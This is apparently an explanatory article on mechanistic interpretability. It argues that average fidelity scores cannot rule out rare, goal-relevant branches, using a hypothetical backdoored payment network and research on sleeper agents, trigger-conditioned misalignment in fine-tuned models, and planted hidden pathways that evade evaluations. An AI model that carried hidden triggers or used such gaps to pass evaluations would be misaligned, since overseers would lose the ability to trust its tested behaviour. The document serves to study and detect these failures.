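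The same formula gives an upper bound on the disagreement rate when n tests have produced no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95 percent. So 10,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, but that bound is 600 times the rate of the branch. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation for any level of confidence. Catching an error of rate ρ with probability 1 − β takes ln(1/β)/ρ random tests, which is about 3/ρ when β is 5 percent.

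In the payment network, about 100 of the 10,000 tests fail because of the errors near the limit. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to a kind of failure that has not appeared, such as a wrong answer on a payment far over the limit, and only if someone checks that none of the failures are of that kind. That can be a lot of work, because 6 million tests would produce about 60,000 failures, of which the branch would cause three on average.

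The average score is far less sensitive to the branch. The branch lowers the score by about 0.00005 percentage points, while the standard error of a 99 percent score on 10,000 tests is 0.1 percentage points, about 2,000 times as large. Reducing the standard error to the size of the shift would take roughly 40 billion tests.

Ten thousand tests without a hit are only weak evidence that the network has no branch of this size. By Bayes' rule, a researcher who gave the branch a 10 percent chance before the tests should give it a 9.96 percent chance afterward, because the result is almost as likely with the branch as without it. Six million tests without a hit would lower the probability to about half a percent.

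Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the general problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. If an event's probability is well below 1/n, its observed frequency in n samples is almost always zero, so the samples can't show whether the probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To measure the true frequencies of rare outputs in small language models, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for every input distribution they studied. The same number of tests on the payment network would reach its rare branch about 2,100 times. Other estimators need far fewer samples but rely on their own assumptions.

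A bank, however, can easily reach such numbers. In 100 million daily payments, the branch would cause about 50 wrong approvals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that the rarity of a failure is often relative, and that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. Both papers add that a change in the input distribution can make a rare failure common, especially if the change is deliberate. A thief who learns the code will put it on every payment, and the network will approve all of them. The figure of 5 in 10 million describes the evaluation distribution and doesn't limit how many wrong approvals the thief can get.

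### Three places where a branch can lie

An unnoticed branch may be in the *measured residual*, the share of tests that failed. If 100 of 10,000 tests failed, a branch could have caused some or all of those failures. Researchers would then already have the evidence, but would still need to sort the failures and see what they have in common.

The branch may also lie in the *sampling gap*, meaning that the evaluation distribution D can produce the condition that triggers it, but the condition didn't occur in any of the tests. This is the most likely situation after 10,000 tests of the payment network. More tests from the same distribution will eventually trigger the branch.

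The branch may instead lie *outside the support* of D, the set of inputs that D can produce. Suppose the researchers test on last year's payments, but the code came into use this year. D then gives the code a probability of zero. Even if the true score, over infinitely many tests, were 100 percent, the network could do anything with payments that carry the code.

Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that when an observer infers a system's mechanisms by watching it, more data closes the gap left by input combinations that haven't occurred yet but could, but not the gap left by combinations with zero probability. If two explanations fit all the data but differ on a fraction d of the possible interventions, the observer sees the same data whichever is true, and so reaches the same conclusion. That conclusion must differ from at least one of the explanations on at least d/2 of the interventions. In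 the worst case, the observer is therefore wrong on at least that fraction, however much data they have.

Their experiments show the difference with images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label says whether the selected digit is 5 or more. In the basic version, large digits (5 or more) are always reddish and small ones greenish, so colour predicts the label as well as shape does. They trained ordinary image classifiers on this task and then edited single digits, either changing the colour or replacing a large digit with a small one or vice versa. The table gives the share of edits on which a classifier departed from the shape-based rule.

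| Training images | Colour always matches size | 1 digit in 100 has a random colour | 1 digit in 10 has a random colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

When colour always matches size, the classifiers learn to rely on colour, and training on 600 times as much data does not correct this. With 1,000 or more training images, they make no errors on new images of the same kind. When a few digits have random colours, the data distribution includes digits whose colour and size don't match, so more data helps, though slowly if such digits are rare.

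The researchers found much the same when they checked high-level models of purpose-built networks. Networks trained on the perfectly matched colours scored 100 percent on new images of that kind, but a high-level model based on shape mispredicted 32 percent of the interventions on them, and 52 percent in a simpler version that used only pure red and pure green. Unlike the payment network's branch, these mismatches are large and common, but tests on the original kind of image would never have revealed them either.

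Tests can also miss a rare branch because they leave out the contexts in which an intervention activates it. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network that answers A, B or C and also receives a number representing context. An intervention designed to produce A does so when the number is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, the same intervention produces C, although no number in that range leads to C without the intervention. Tests that used only numbers below 0.75 would give a perfect score. Grant, Han and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every possible context, which would be necessary to find all such cases.

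Researchers usually respond to a mediocre score by improving the high-level model. If this raises the score from 95 to 99 percent, the measured residual falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, which is too small to include a branch that causes disagreement on 2 percent of tests. The remaining failures are also easier to search, since the payment network's branch would account for 1 in 20,000 of them instead of 1 in 100,000.

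But the improvement doesn't shrink the sampling gap, which depends on the number of tests. After ten thousand tests, a kind of failure that never appeared could still occur at a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, whether the tests produced 500 failures of other kinds or 100. A better high-level model also doesn't add any inputs to the support of D.

Some ways of raising the score make a branch harder to find. The bank's researchers might drop payments near the limit from the tests, on the reasonable grounds that errors there are harmless. The score would rise from 99 to 99.99995 percent without any change to the network or the high-level model. If they also dropped payments with unusual reference codes, perhaps because those are awkward to process, the score would reach 100 percent because the branch would be outside the support.

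### From an average to the missing guarantee

The argument that a high score does not rule out a goal-relevant branch has four premises:

1. *The score is an average.* This is true of IIA, and loss recovered is calculated from average losses.
2. *The average limits how much disagreement there is under D, but not where it lies.* An IIA of 99 percent fits any disagreement set with a probability of 1 percent. It also fits any behaviour whatsoever on inputs that D never produces.
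3. *A network can contain a branch whose condition has a tiny probability under D, or none.* The payment network needs only a code detector and a connection that overrides the refusal, both of which are easy to build from neurons.
4. *The rarity of the condition does not limit what the branch does when the condition holds.* The same code detector could override a refusal of ten dollars or of ten million. In particular, the branch can change which outcome the outputs serve.

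A high score alone therefore does not rule out a goal-relevant branch in the network.

The possibility of a rare branch doesn't make one likely, or make a high score worthless. If D matches actual use and no single error can do much harm, a low disagreement rate does limit the average harm, though how to measure that harm is a separate question. Many researchers don't need a guarantee about every input. Someone studying how a language model usually makes verbs agree with their subjects can ignore one sentence in a million. Grant and colleagues worry about untested contexts, but they think that sufficiently large sets of test interventions are good enough for many practical projects. The possibility of a rare branch matters when someone uses the score to support a claim about every input, such as "this network never approves a payment over the limit".

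For real networks, the third premise is the most open to doubt. One could argue that a branch would leave traces inside the network that would show up in other evidence. That argument depends on how well agreement on tested inputs extends to untested ones. One could also argue that training would never produce the branch.

### Whether training can produce such branches

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on the training data. A condition that holds for one example in a million barely affects that average, so training is unlikely to produce a branch for it. If the condition never occurs in the data, a branch for it would not reduce the loss at all. On this view, the payment network is logically possible but will never occur in practice.

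The objection is strong against branches that arise without a specific cause, but much weaker if someone inserts the branch deliberately or the training data happen to link a behaviour to a condition.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately created rare branches by training language models to misbehave only when the input contained a particular trigger. They called these models "sleeper agents". The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training designed to remove it. In some instances, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers better. These models then looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the trigger was present. Later results are less uniform, and *Backdoor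 Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the evidence that fine-tuning removes such behaviour as mixed.

A trigger can also arise without anyone intending it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on recipes. One fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to cooking, 100 times each, and it gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3 percent when they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 1.4 percent when they asked for historical guests for a seafood dinner. The recipes linked fish to poison but contained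 nothing about boredom, money or dinner guests, so the model had extended both the bad behaviour and its trigger beyond the training data.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it misbehave on many unrelated topics, and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmless conversations to repair it. The misbehaviour almost disappeared on ordinary questions. When told to format its answers as Python code, the model still misbehaved in 0.41 percent of them, about ten times the rate without the instruction. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The repair clearly helped, and 0.41 percent is a low rate, but a standard evaluation would have passed the model despite the remaining misbehaviour.

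One of their results corrects an earlier evaluation. Previous research had found no broad misbehaviour in models trained to write insecure code when the user asked for it for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues put the same general questions to such models, based on GPT-4.1, but framed them as preparation for a class. Now 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned. The earlier finding was right for the questions it covered, and the condition lay outside them. (Models based on GPT-4o showed much less of this, about 0.3 percent.)

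A condition can also be uncommon in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues describe an existing dataset with about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 that pair a distinctive formatting instruction with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 trained on it normally behaves well and calls itself ChatGPT, but with the formatting instruction it can take on the Hitler persona. That instruction is still about 30,000 times as common as the code in the payment network.

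These experiments answer part of the objection by showing that training can produce persistent conditional behaviour that ordinary evaluations miss. They do not show that a network trained on ordinary data will have a branch as narrow as a single reference code, and Dubiński and colleagues call their own setup small-scale and artificial. It is less clear whether something similar occurs in networks that nobody has tampered with. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) hypothesizes that such networks may have learned erroneous features that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

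Even where the objection succeeds, the score is not the reason to rule out a rare branch. If a bank can be confident that its network has no hidden exception because it knows where all the training data came from, it would be just as justified in that confidence without any interchange interventions.

### Scores for networks with a known hidden pathway

No published study appears to have tested this directly by training a network with a branch that responds to a rare input, proposing a high-level model that omits the branch, and reporting that model's fidelity score. Two papers from September 2026 come close.

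Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each pathway starts from artificial units that measure the network's internal state along some direction and activate only when the value exceeds a threshold. The threshold is slightly higher than the largest value any benchmark prompt produces, so the pathways stay inactive on those prompts and the models behave as before. But an intervention can push the internal state over the threshold. Because they could switch the pathways off, Liu and Chen knew which interventions depended on them.

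They then ran distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the network to stand for a high-level variable. One task was choosing between "he" and "she" in sentences about people such as kings and queens. With three of the four types of pathway present, 81 to 100 percent of the search's successful interventions on this task got most of their effect from the planted pathways. In these cases, the network gave the answer the high-level model predicted, but through a route it never used on the benchmark prompts. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1 percent in the smallest model to 76 percent in one of the largest.

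These pathways raised the score, whereas the payment network's branch lowers it imperceptibly. They also respond to altered internal states, not to a rare input. The results are therefore little evidence of how often a rare-input branch would go unnoticed, but they are another reason not to take a rising score at face value, at least when a search for the alignment produced it.

Such pathways may not be common in practice. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied on activity outside neurons' normal range. On the planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 percent of cases when individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The low figure for unmodified models is therefore good evidence against hidden pathways that push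 individual neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against those that rely on unusual combinations.

Khanzadeh and colleagues planted a misleading unit in three of their digit networks. It appeared to represent the pointer digit, but the network's routing ignored it and used a separate set of neurons. On ordinary images, the unit and those neurons always agreed. All of the researchers' candidate high-level models assumed that the unit mattered. Their procedure runs only interventions on which the remaining candidates disagree, discards the candidates that predict the wrong result, and stops when the rest all agree. If one of the original candidates is right, the survivors' predictions are then guaranteed for every intervention up to a chosen size. Here none was right, and when the researchers allowed larger interventions, including changes to the unit itself, 97 percent of the runs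 ended in a false guarantee. All the candidates made the same prediction about the unit, so the procedure did not require testing it.

Researchers with several rival models of the payment network could make the same mistake. If the code appears in none of the models, the researchers have no reason to test it when they compare the models with each other. Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend adding some randomly chosen interventions, and twenty of these exposed 69 percent of the false guarantees. This worked because the mismatch affected a large share of all interventions. But twenty random tests of the payment network would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding its branch.

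## Whether agreement on tested inputs extends to untested ones

Nobody can test every input, so a claim about the remaining inputs has to rest on what the tests show about the network's mechanism. Interchange interventions show more about it than ordinary output tests do. A network could get the right answer on a thousand inputs in many ways, some of which would fail on the next input. If its answer also changes as the high-level model predicts whenever someone overwrites a variable, we can rule out many of those ways. A network that really compares each payment with the limit should also do so for untested amounts.

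Interchange interventions also put the network into states that no input produces. All six failures of the small "and" network occurred in such states, so ordinary inputs would never have revealed them.

But a swap only recombines values that the tested inputs produce, so swaps are good at covering new combinations of those values and do almost nothing to cover a value that never came up. Suppose the bank's researchers draw 10,000 payments and run every ordered pair, which makes 100 million swaps. That many independent tests would hit the payment network's branch about 50 times. The swaps all reuse the same 10,000 payments, however, so the code detector is off in every run unless one of those payments carries the code. The chance that one does is only 1 percent.

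### Predicting errors from a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that agreement extends to untested inputs, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They gave Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct five tasks: picking out the name that appears only once in a sentence, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. For each task, they took a high-level model from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables in the language model, using inputs that the language model answered correctly. They then changed the inputs and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

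In the name task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives something away, and the right answer is the other person. The high-level model has a variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name. To judge a new prompt, Huang and colleagues copy the activations that encode this variable from the new prompt into runs on older prompts that the network is known to answer correctly. If the network then always picks the name in the same position as the new prompt's right answer, it has probably computed the variable in the usual way, so they predict that it will answer the new prompt correctly. They call this *counterfactual simulation*.

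They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The usual alternative to their score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. The table compares the two scores for four of the ten changes, using the best variant of the confidence score for each.

| Change to the inputs | Model's accuracy, before and after | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
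|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names instead of American ones | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| A misleading extra option in exam questions | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Reworded question about a Harry Potter passage | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. The table shows a large gain over confidence for names and prices, where researchers know the mechanism well, and a small gain for the exam questions and the Harry Potter question, where they know it only partly.

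These results support the optimistic argument in a limited form. Someone with a new input in hand can use the mechanism to judge whether the network has handled it properly. That is different from a good fit on old inputs guaranteeing a good fit on new ones, and the accuracy figures point the other way. The high-level model for the name task always gives the right name, so each wrong answer is a disagreement with it. When Huang and colleagues rephrased the prompt for this task, accuracy fell from 98 to 71 percent, which means that the disagreement rate without any intervention rose from 2 to 29 percent. (They deliberately picked changes that lowered accuracy, so this is not a typical figure.)

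They also checked whether a higher IIA goes with better predictions. It did on the original kind of input, but the relation disappeared among high-level models with an IIA close to 100 percent, where it would be most useful. Some early-layer representations had a high IIA but predicted poorly on changed inputs, probably because the network computes them equally well whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

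Their changes don't much resemble a rare branch, because they are designed to keep the task the same. For example, checking whether a price lies between two bounds is the same task in pounds as in dollars. The model then goes wrong because it no longer carries out its usual procedure reliably. In the payment network, by contrast, the neurons for "over the limit" work perfectly when the code is present, but a separate part of the network overrides them.

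Whether counterfactual simulation would catch that override depends on how the researcher works out the expected result. Suppose the researcher takes an over-limit payment with the code, which the network approves, and copies the values of its "over the limit" neurons into runs on payments without the code. The network refuses all of those payments. If the expected result comes from the network's own answer to the original payment, which was to approve it, every run is a mismatch and the original payment looks suspicious. If it comes from the input, which is over the limit, the expected result is refusal, so every run is a match and the original payment passes. Huang and colleagues allow either method. Both require the researcher to have a payment with the code to start from.

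The share of warnings that are real also depends on how rare wrong answers are. Half the answers in their test sets are wrong. On such a set, if a warning went off for 90 percent of wrong answers and 1 percent of right ones, 99 percent of the warnings would be real. If only 1 payment in 2 million were a wrong approval, the same warning would produce about 22,000 false alarms for each real one.

### Choosing between circuits by their score

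A score can also mislead when researchers use it to choose between explanations. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this for circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. The usual score for a circuit is its *faithfulness*, which is how little the network's output changes when researchers replace all signals from outside the circuit. The replacements may be zeros, averages, or activations from other prompts (resampling). Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and asked how often the one with higher faithfulness did worse on new prompts. They call this reversal *misranking*.

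The tests closest to actual practice used circuits that four automatic search methods had found in small pretrained language models for four tasks: the name task, completing a range of years, completing a Python function's documentation, and forming acronyms. With resampling, the more faithful circuit was the worse one in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss in those pairs was only 1 or 2 percentage points.

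The figure of 11.75 percentage points comes from one search method, Edge-SP, with zeros as the replacement. It is easy to misread as a drop in performance between old and new prompts. Geng and colleagues arrived at it as follows:

1. Take two circuits of the same size that Edge-SP found for the same task.
2. On 100 prompts, replace everything outside each circuit with zeros, and score how closely the output probabilities match those of the intact network.
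3. On 100 other prompts, use resampling instead, and count how often each circuit gives the same answer as the intact network. (For the year task, count how often it gives a valid year.)
4. Keep only the pairs in which the circuit with the better score in step 2 does worse in step 3. These were 42.9 percent of all pairs.
5. Average the difference in step 3 over those pairs.

Someone who always chose the more faithful circuit would therefore lose 11.75 points in 42.9 percent of cases and nothing in the others, or about 5 points on average. With resampling in both steps, they would lose 1.96 points in 13.2 percent of cases, or about a quarter of a point on average.

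The prompts, the scoring method and the replacement all change between steps 2 and 3. Switching from zeros to resampling in step 2 reduces the loss so sharply that most of the 11.75 points must come from the replacement, not the new prompts. The new prompts also follow the same templates as the old ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, but it shows that a faithfulness score depends heavily on the choice of replacement, which has nothing to do with how the network ordinarily runs.

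Geng and colleagues explain the reversals by this dependence. The parts of a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and if those signals are unnatural, a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate them. They picked 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the network's original signals around both circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one repair put the better circuit ahead on both the old and new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring the signals at about 5 percent of the places where they enter was enough. They concede that the restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute itself. Still, a circuit that depends so much on a few outside signals might also behave differently when an unusual input changes those signals, though Geng and colleagues did not test this.

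A published explanation of a network may not hold on new prompts. Under resampling, a previously published circuit for the documentation task gives the same answer as the intact network on only 34 percent of new prompts, compared with 99 percent for the published circuit for the name task.

### Circuits found on different inputs

If a circuit depends on the inputs researchers used to find it, there is little reason to trust it on others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence by varying how common the words in their prompts were. The task is pure copying. The model reads five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated ones, then the first five again, and has to continue with the sixth. They ran an automatic search for circuits on four bands of word frequency and on a natural mixture, three times each, in five language models with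 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits looked quite different from each other. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5 percent of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6 percent, so repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did.

The differences between the circuits mostly did not affect what they did. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one band to a core shared by all the circuits, accuracy on the other bands rose 81 to 97 percent as much as it did on that band. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. These results support the optimistic view, since a circuit found on one kind of word usually works on another.

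One exception was the largest model, where circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1 percent on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7 percent on rarer ones, although the model itself gets at least 92.9 percent right in every band. This asymmetry may be specific to copying, because its direction reversed in four of the five models on a second task, subject-verb agreement. The main comparison left out the rarest words because only 97 of them were suitable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues studied those separately, circuits found on the rarest words again carried over to the others better than the reverse in the three largest models.

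Varying word frequency is a weak test, however, because the model should copy a rare word in the same way as a common one, and apparently it does. A stronger test includes inputs that require an extra step. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, some of which need one rule and some several. The circuits for proofs with several rules contained components missing from the circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Removing these components from one model lowered its accuracy on proofs with several rules but left its accuracy on single-rule proofs largely intact. Researchers who tested that model only on single-rule proofs would see little effect from removing the components and have no reason to include them in an explanation.

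### Alignments flexible enough to fit any algorithm

So far the high-level model or circuit has been at least roughly right on the tested inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that a perfect score need not mean even that much if the alignment can take any form. Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation, which is a linear map. Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible map between a layer's activations and the values that stand for the variables. They prove that under five assumptions, some such map makes a given network pass every interchange intervention for any given algorithm:

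- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs always produce different internal states.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one internal state that leads to it.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network gives the right answer to the task on every input, and so does the algorithm.

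The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Because no two inputs share an internal state, the map can in effect determine the input from its state. When a test combines a variable from one input with the rest of the state from another, the map can translate that combination into whichever internal state makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the final state into an output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

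The proof does not show that anyone could find such a map from limited data, so the paper also reports experiments that use a small reversible neural network as the map. The clearest test is a network with random weights, which has learned no algorithm. On the hierarchical equality task, a random network reached an IIA of over 80 percent. On the name task, untrained language models of every size tested reached 100 percent. One language model with 410 million parameters starts to learn the name task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most flexible map its IIA was close to 100 percent throughout training. With a rotation as the map, its IIA rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

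These perfect scores came from test prompts that had not been used in the search for the map but contained the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for the search and another for the test, IIA was low. High scores on new prompts of the same kind therefore did not show that the agreement would extend even to prompts with different names, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful check on any alignment found by a search.

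Using only linear maps, where the proof does not apply, reduces the problem considerably, but a high score can still come partly from the search for the map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for the restriction. It reports that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although some smaller networks seem to have them. Sutter and colleagues are less comfortable with the restriction and cite what they consider strong evidence that some concepts are not linear. They also found that even a linear map sometimes gave an IIA above the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task itself.

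The payment network violates the fifth assumption, because it approves over-limit payments that carry the code, while the high-level model refuses them. A flexible alignment can raise the score on swaps and make a wrong high-level model look right, but it does not affect what the network does in an ordinary run, which involves no swaps. A researcher who runs an over-limit payment with the code will therefore see the wrong approval, however flexible the alignment is.

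### A condition that the network checks on every input

There is another reason for optimism, one that doesn't require the branch to change any output. To act on a rare condition, a network has to check every input for it, because only the check can pick out the inputs that meet it. The payment network has to check the reference of every payment, so the machinery for the branch runs in all 10,000 tests, even if the code never appears.

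A concrete detector shows what this could be worth. Suppose that references are six random digits, so that any particular code appears on 1 payment in a million. Let m be the number of digits that match the code in the right position. One neuron computes

detector = max(0, m − 5)

which is 1 if all six digits match and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, it overrides the refusal.

Scores that compare outputs miss this neuron. It is 0 on practically every payment, so an interchange intervention on "over the limit" leaves it at 0, and causal scrubbing replaces one 0 with another. Setting it to zero or to its average has no noticeable effect either. The search for an alignment also misses it because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, the search fixes in advance only how to read the network's output and leaves some of the internal state unused. The noise test of Méloux and colleagues can detect it,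 however, because the signal is a single neuron and a random positive number in it would switch the branch on.

A researcher could instead find the code by reading the activations. Before negative values become 0, the neuron holds the number m − 5, which is higher the more digits match. At least one digit matches on about 47 percent of payments (1 − 0.9⁶). In 10,000 payments, each digit appears in each position about 1,000 times, so the researcher could compare those payments with the rest and find the six digits that raise the number. The same 10,000 runs have less than a 1 percent chance of revealing the branch through a wrong approval. If the network has one input neuron for each digit in each position, sixty in all, the researcher could also read the code directly from the weights without running any payments, because six of those neurons have a weight of 1 into the detector and the other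 fifty-four have a weight of 0.

The example is convenient, and the researcher still has to pick out this neuron from thousands, many of which are also rarely active, but for harmless reasons. Trained networks often spread a quantity over many neurons that also do other things. If the network scrambled the reference before comparing it, a partial match would look no different from no match, so ordinary payments would reveal nothing about the code.

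The premise that the network checks the condition on every input is also uncertain. Every neuron computes something on every input, but a later step of a check may be meaningful only if an earlier step succeeded. Huang and colleagues noticed that in the price task, the language model may answer "no" without using the upper bound when the item costs less than the lower bound. A branch with several conditions could work the same way, so that the part of the network that identifies the rare input computes nothing meaningful on most other inputs.

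Reading activations has had mixed success for variables that researchers have already located. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a variable's value from its activations and treated an unclear reading as a sign of a wrong answer. This predicted errors better than the model's confidence did for prices in another currency (0.777 against 0.631), but worse for Chinese names (0.611 against 0.767).

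The closest result for a network that does branch on a condition comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who wanted to check that their methods could recognize two different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on prompts that contained one of two cues. One cue meant that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and the other that it should ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of the trained models, removing components confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuit search then found different circuits for the two rules, and these circuits did not do the same job. This shows that researchers can locate both sides of a branch in a trained network, at least a small one, if they have prompts with both cues. If every prompt had carried the first cue, a search that keeps only what affects the output would probably have discarded the components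 for the second rule.

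## Sorting inputs by whether the high-level model holds

Bayat Makou and colleagues could look for both circuits because they knew which cue each prompt contained. Researchers usually don't know in advance which inputs a high-level model fits, so some run interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs and sort the inputs by the results. They then learn which inputs the high-level model fits, as well as how often it fits.

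### Several high-level models for one network

If 70 percent of swaps succeed, the high-level model could be mostly right or completely misleading. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) starts from this problem. Earlier research had looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. This paper allows some failures, as well as different high-level models for different inputs.

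The paper's main example is GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The network gets all 1,000 possible inputs right. Each candidate high-level model has one intermediate variable, which holds one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The candidate that holds the total fits perfectly in every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't explain how the network arrives at the total.

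Distributed alignment search located each variable in each of the twelve layers. Up to layer 4, the candidates that hold a single number fit well. By layer 11 only the trivial one does. In between, every candidate except the trivial one fits only partly, and among the sums of two numbers, the first plus the second fits best. Pîslar and her co-authors conclude that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs, so they assign inputs to candidates as follows:

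1. For each candidate, swap every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Rank the inputs by how well they score with the others. Add them to a group in that order, as long as the group's IIA stays at or above a chosen threshold.
3. Give the largest group to the candidate that produced it, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
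4. Give whatever is left to the trivial model.

The *strength* of the combined explanation is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Raising the threshold makes the explanation more accurate on the inputs it covers, but it usually covers fewer of them.

In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than any single candidate at thresholds between 90 and 100 percent, but not at 80 percent. The second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)", has 64 possible inputs. At a threshold of 100 percent, single candidates covered at most half of these inputs, while one combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent. At 80 percent, each single candidate covered all the inputs. An explanation can therefore meet an 80 percent threshold across all inputs and still fit perfectly on at most half of them.

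Some of this gain would appear even if the failures were random, because adding a second candidate can't reduce coverage and a search for groups without failures will find some by luck. Suppose 10 percent of the pairs failed at random. Among 64 inputs, a greedy search of this kind would find a group of about 20 with no failing pairs. A second candidate with its own random failures would then add about 17 of the remaining 44, bringing the total to 58 percent of the inputs. The reported 75 and 88 percent are well above that, so the groups probably reflect something about the network.

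The share of inputs also overstates coverage, because the threshold applies only to pairs within the same group. If one group has half the inputs and another has a quarter, together they cover 75 percent of inputs but only 0.5² + 0.25², or about 31 percent, of the pairs that could be swapped. The first group alone covers 25 percent of pairs, so including the second adds only about 6 percentage points.

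### Buckets of inputs

Li and colleagues use the same kind of pairwise test to find out what is wrong with a single high-level model. Their clearest example is a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to read six symbols and compute "(A and B) or C". A is true if the third and fifth symbols differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth are the same. Each is true half the time. The method has four steps:

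1. *Keep the inputs that the network gets right.* On this task, that is 99.7 percent of them.
2. *Find an alignment.* The researchers deliberately start with a crude high-level model whose only variable is the final answer. Distributed alignment search finds a nearly perfect match at the end of the prompt and a partial match at an earlier position in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78 percent. They investigate the partial match.
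3. *Sort the inputs.* They swap every pair in both directions and join two inputs if both swaps succeed. Then they look for a large group, or *bucket*, in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are joined. Finding the largest possible group is computationally infeasible in general, so they grow groups greedily from the ten inputs with the most joins and keep the biggest.
4. *Train a classifier to predict which bucket an input belongs to.* This tests whether the buckets also exist among inputs that were not used to make them. The classifier can use known properties of the input, such as whether A is true, or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.

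In the main bucket, "A and B" was almost always false. When it is false, the final answer is the same as C, so a part of the network that stores only C looks as if it stores the final answer. Both kinds of classifier could predict which bucket a new input belonged to.

A short calculation shows where the 78 percent comes from. Suppose the aligned part of the network stores exactly C. After a swap, the network combines "A and B" from the base with C from the source. The high-level model predicts the source's final answer. How often they agree depends on "A and B" in the two inputs:

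| "A and B" | Share of pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| False in base and source | 56.25% | 100% |
| True in base and source | 6.25% | 100% |
| True in only one of them | 37.5% | 50% |

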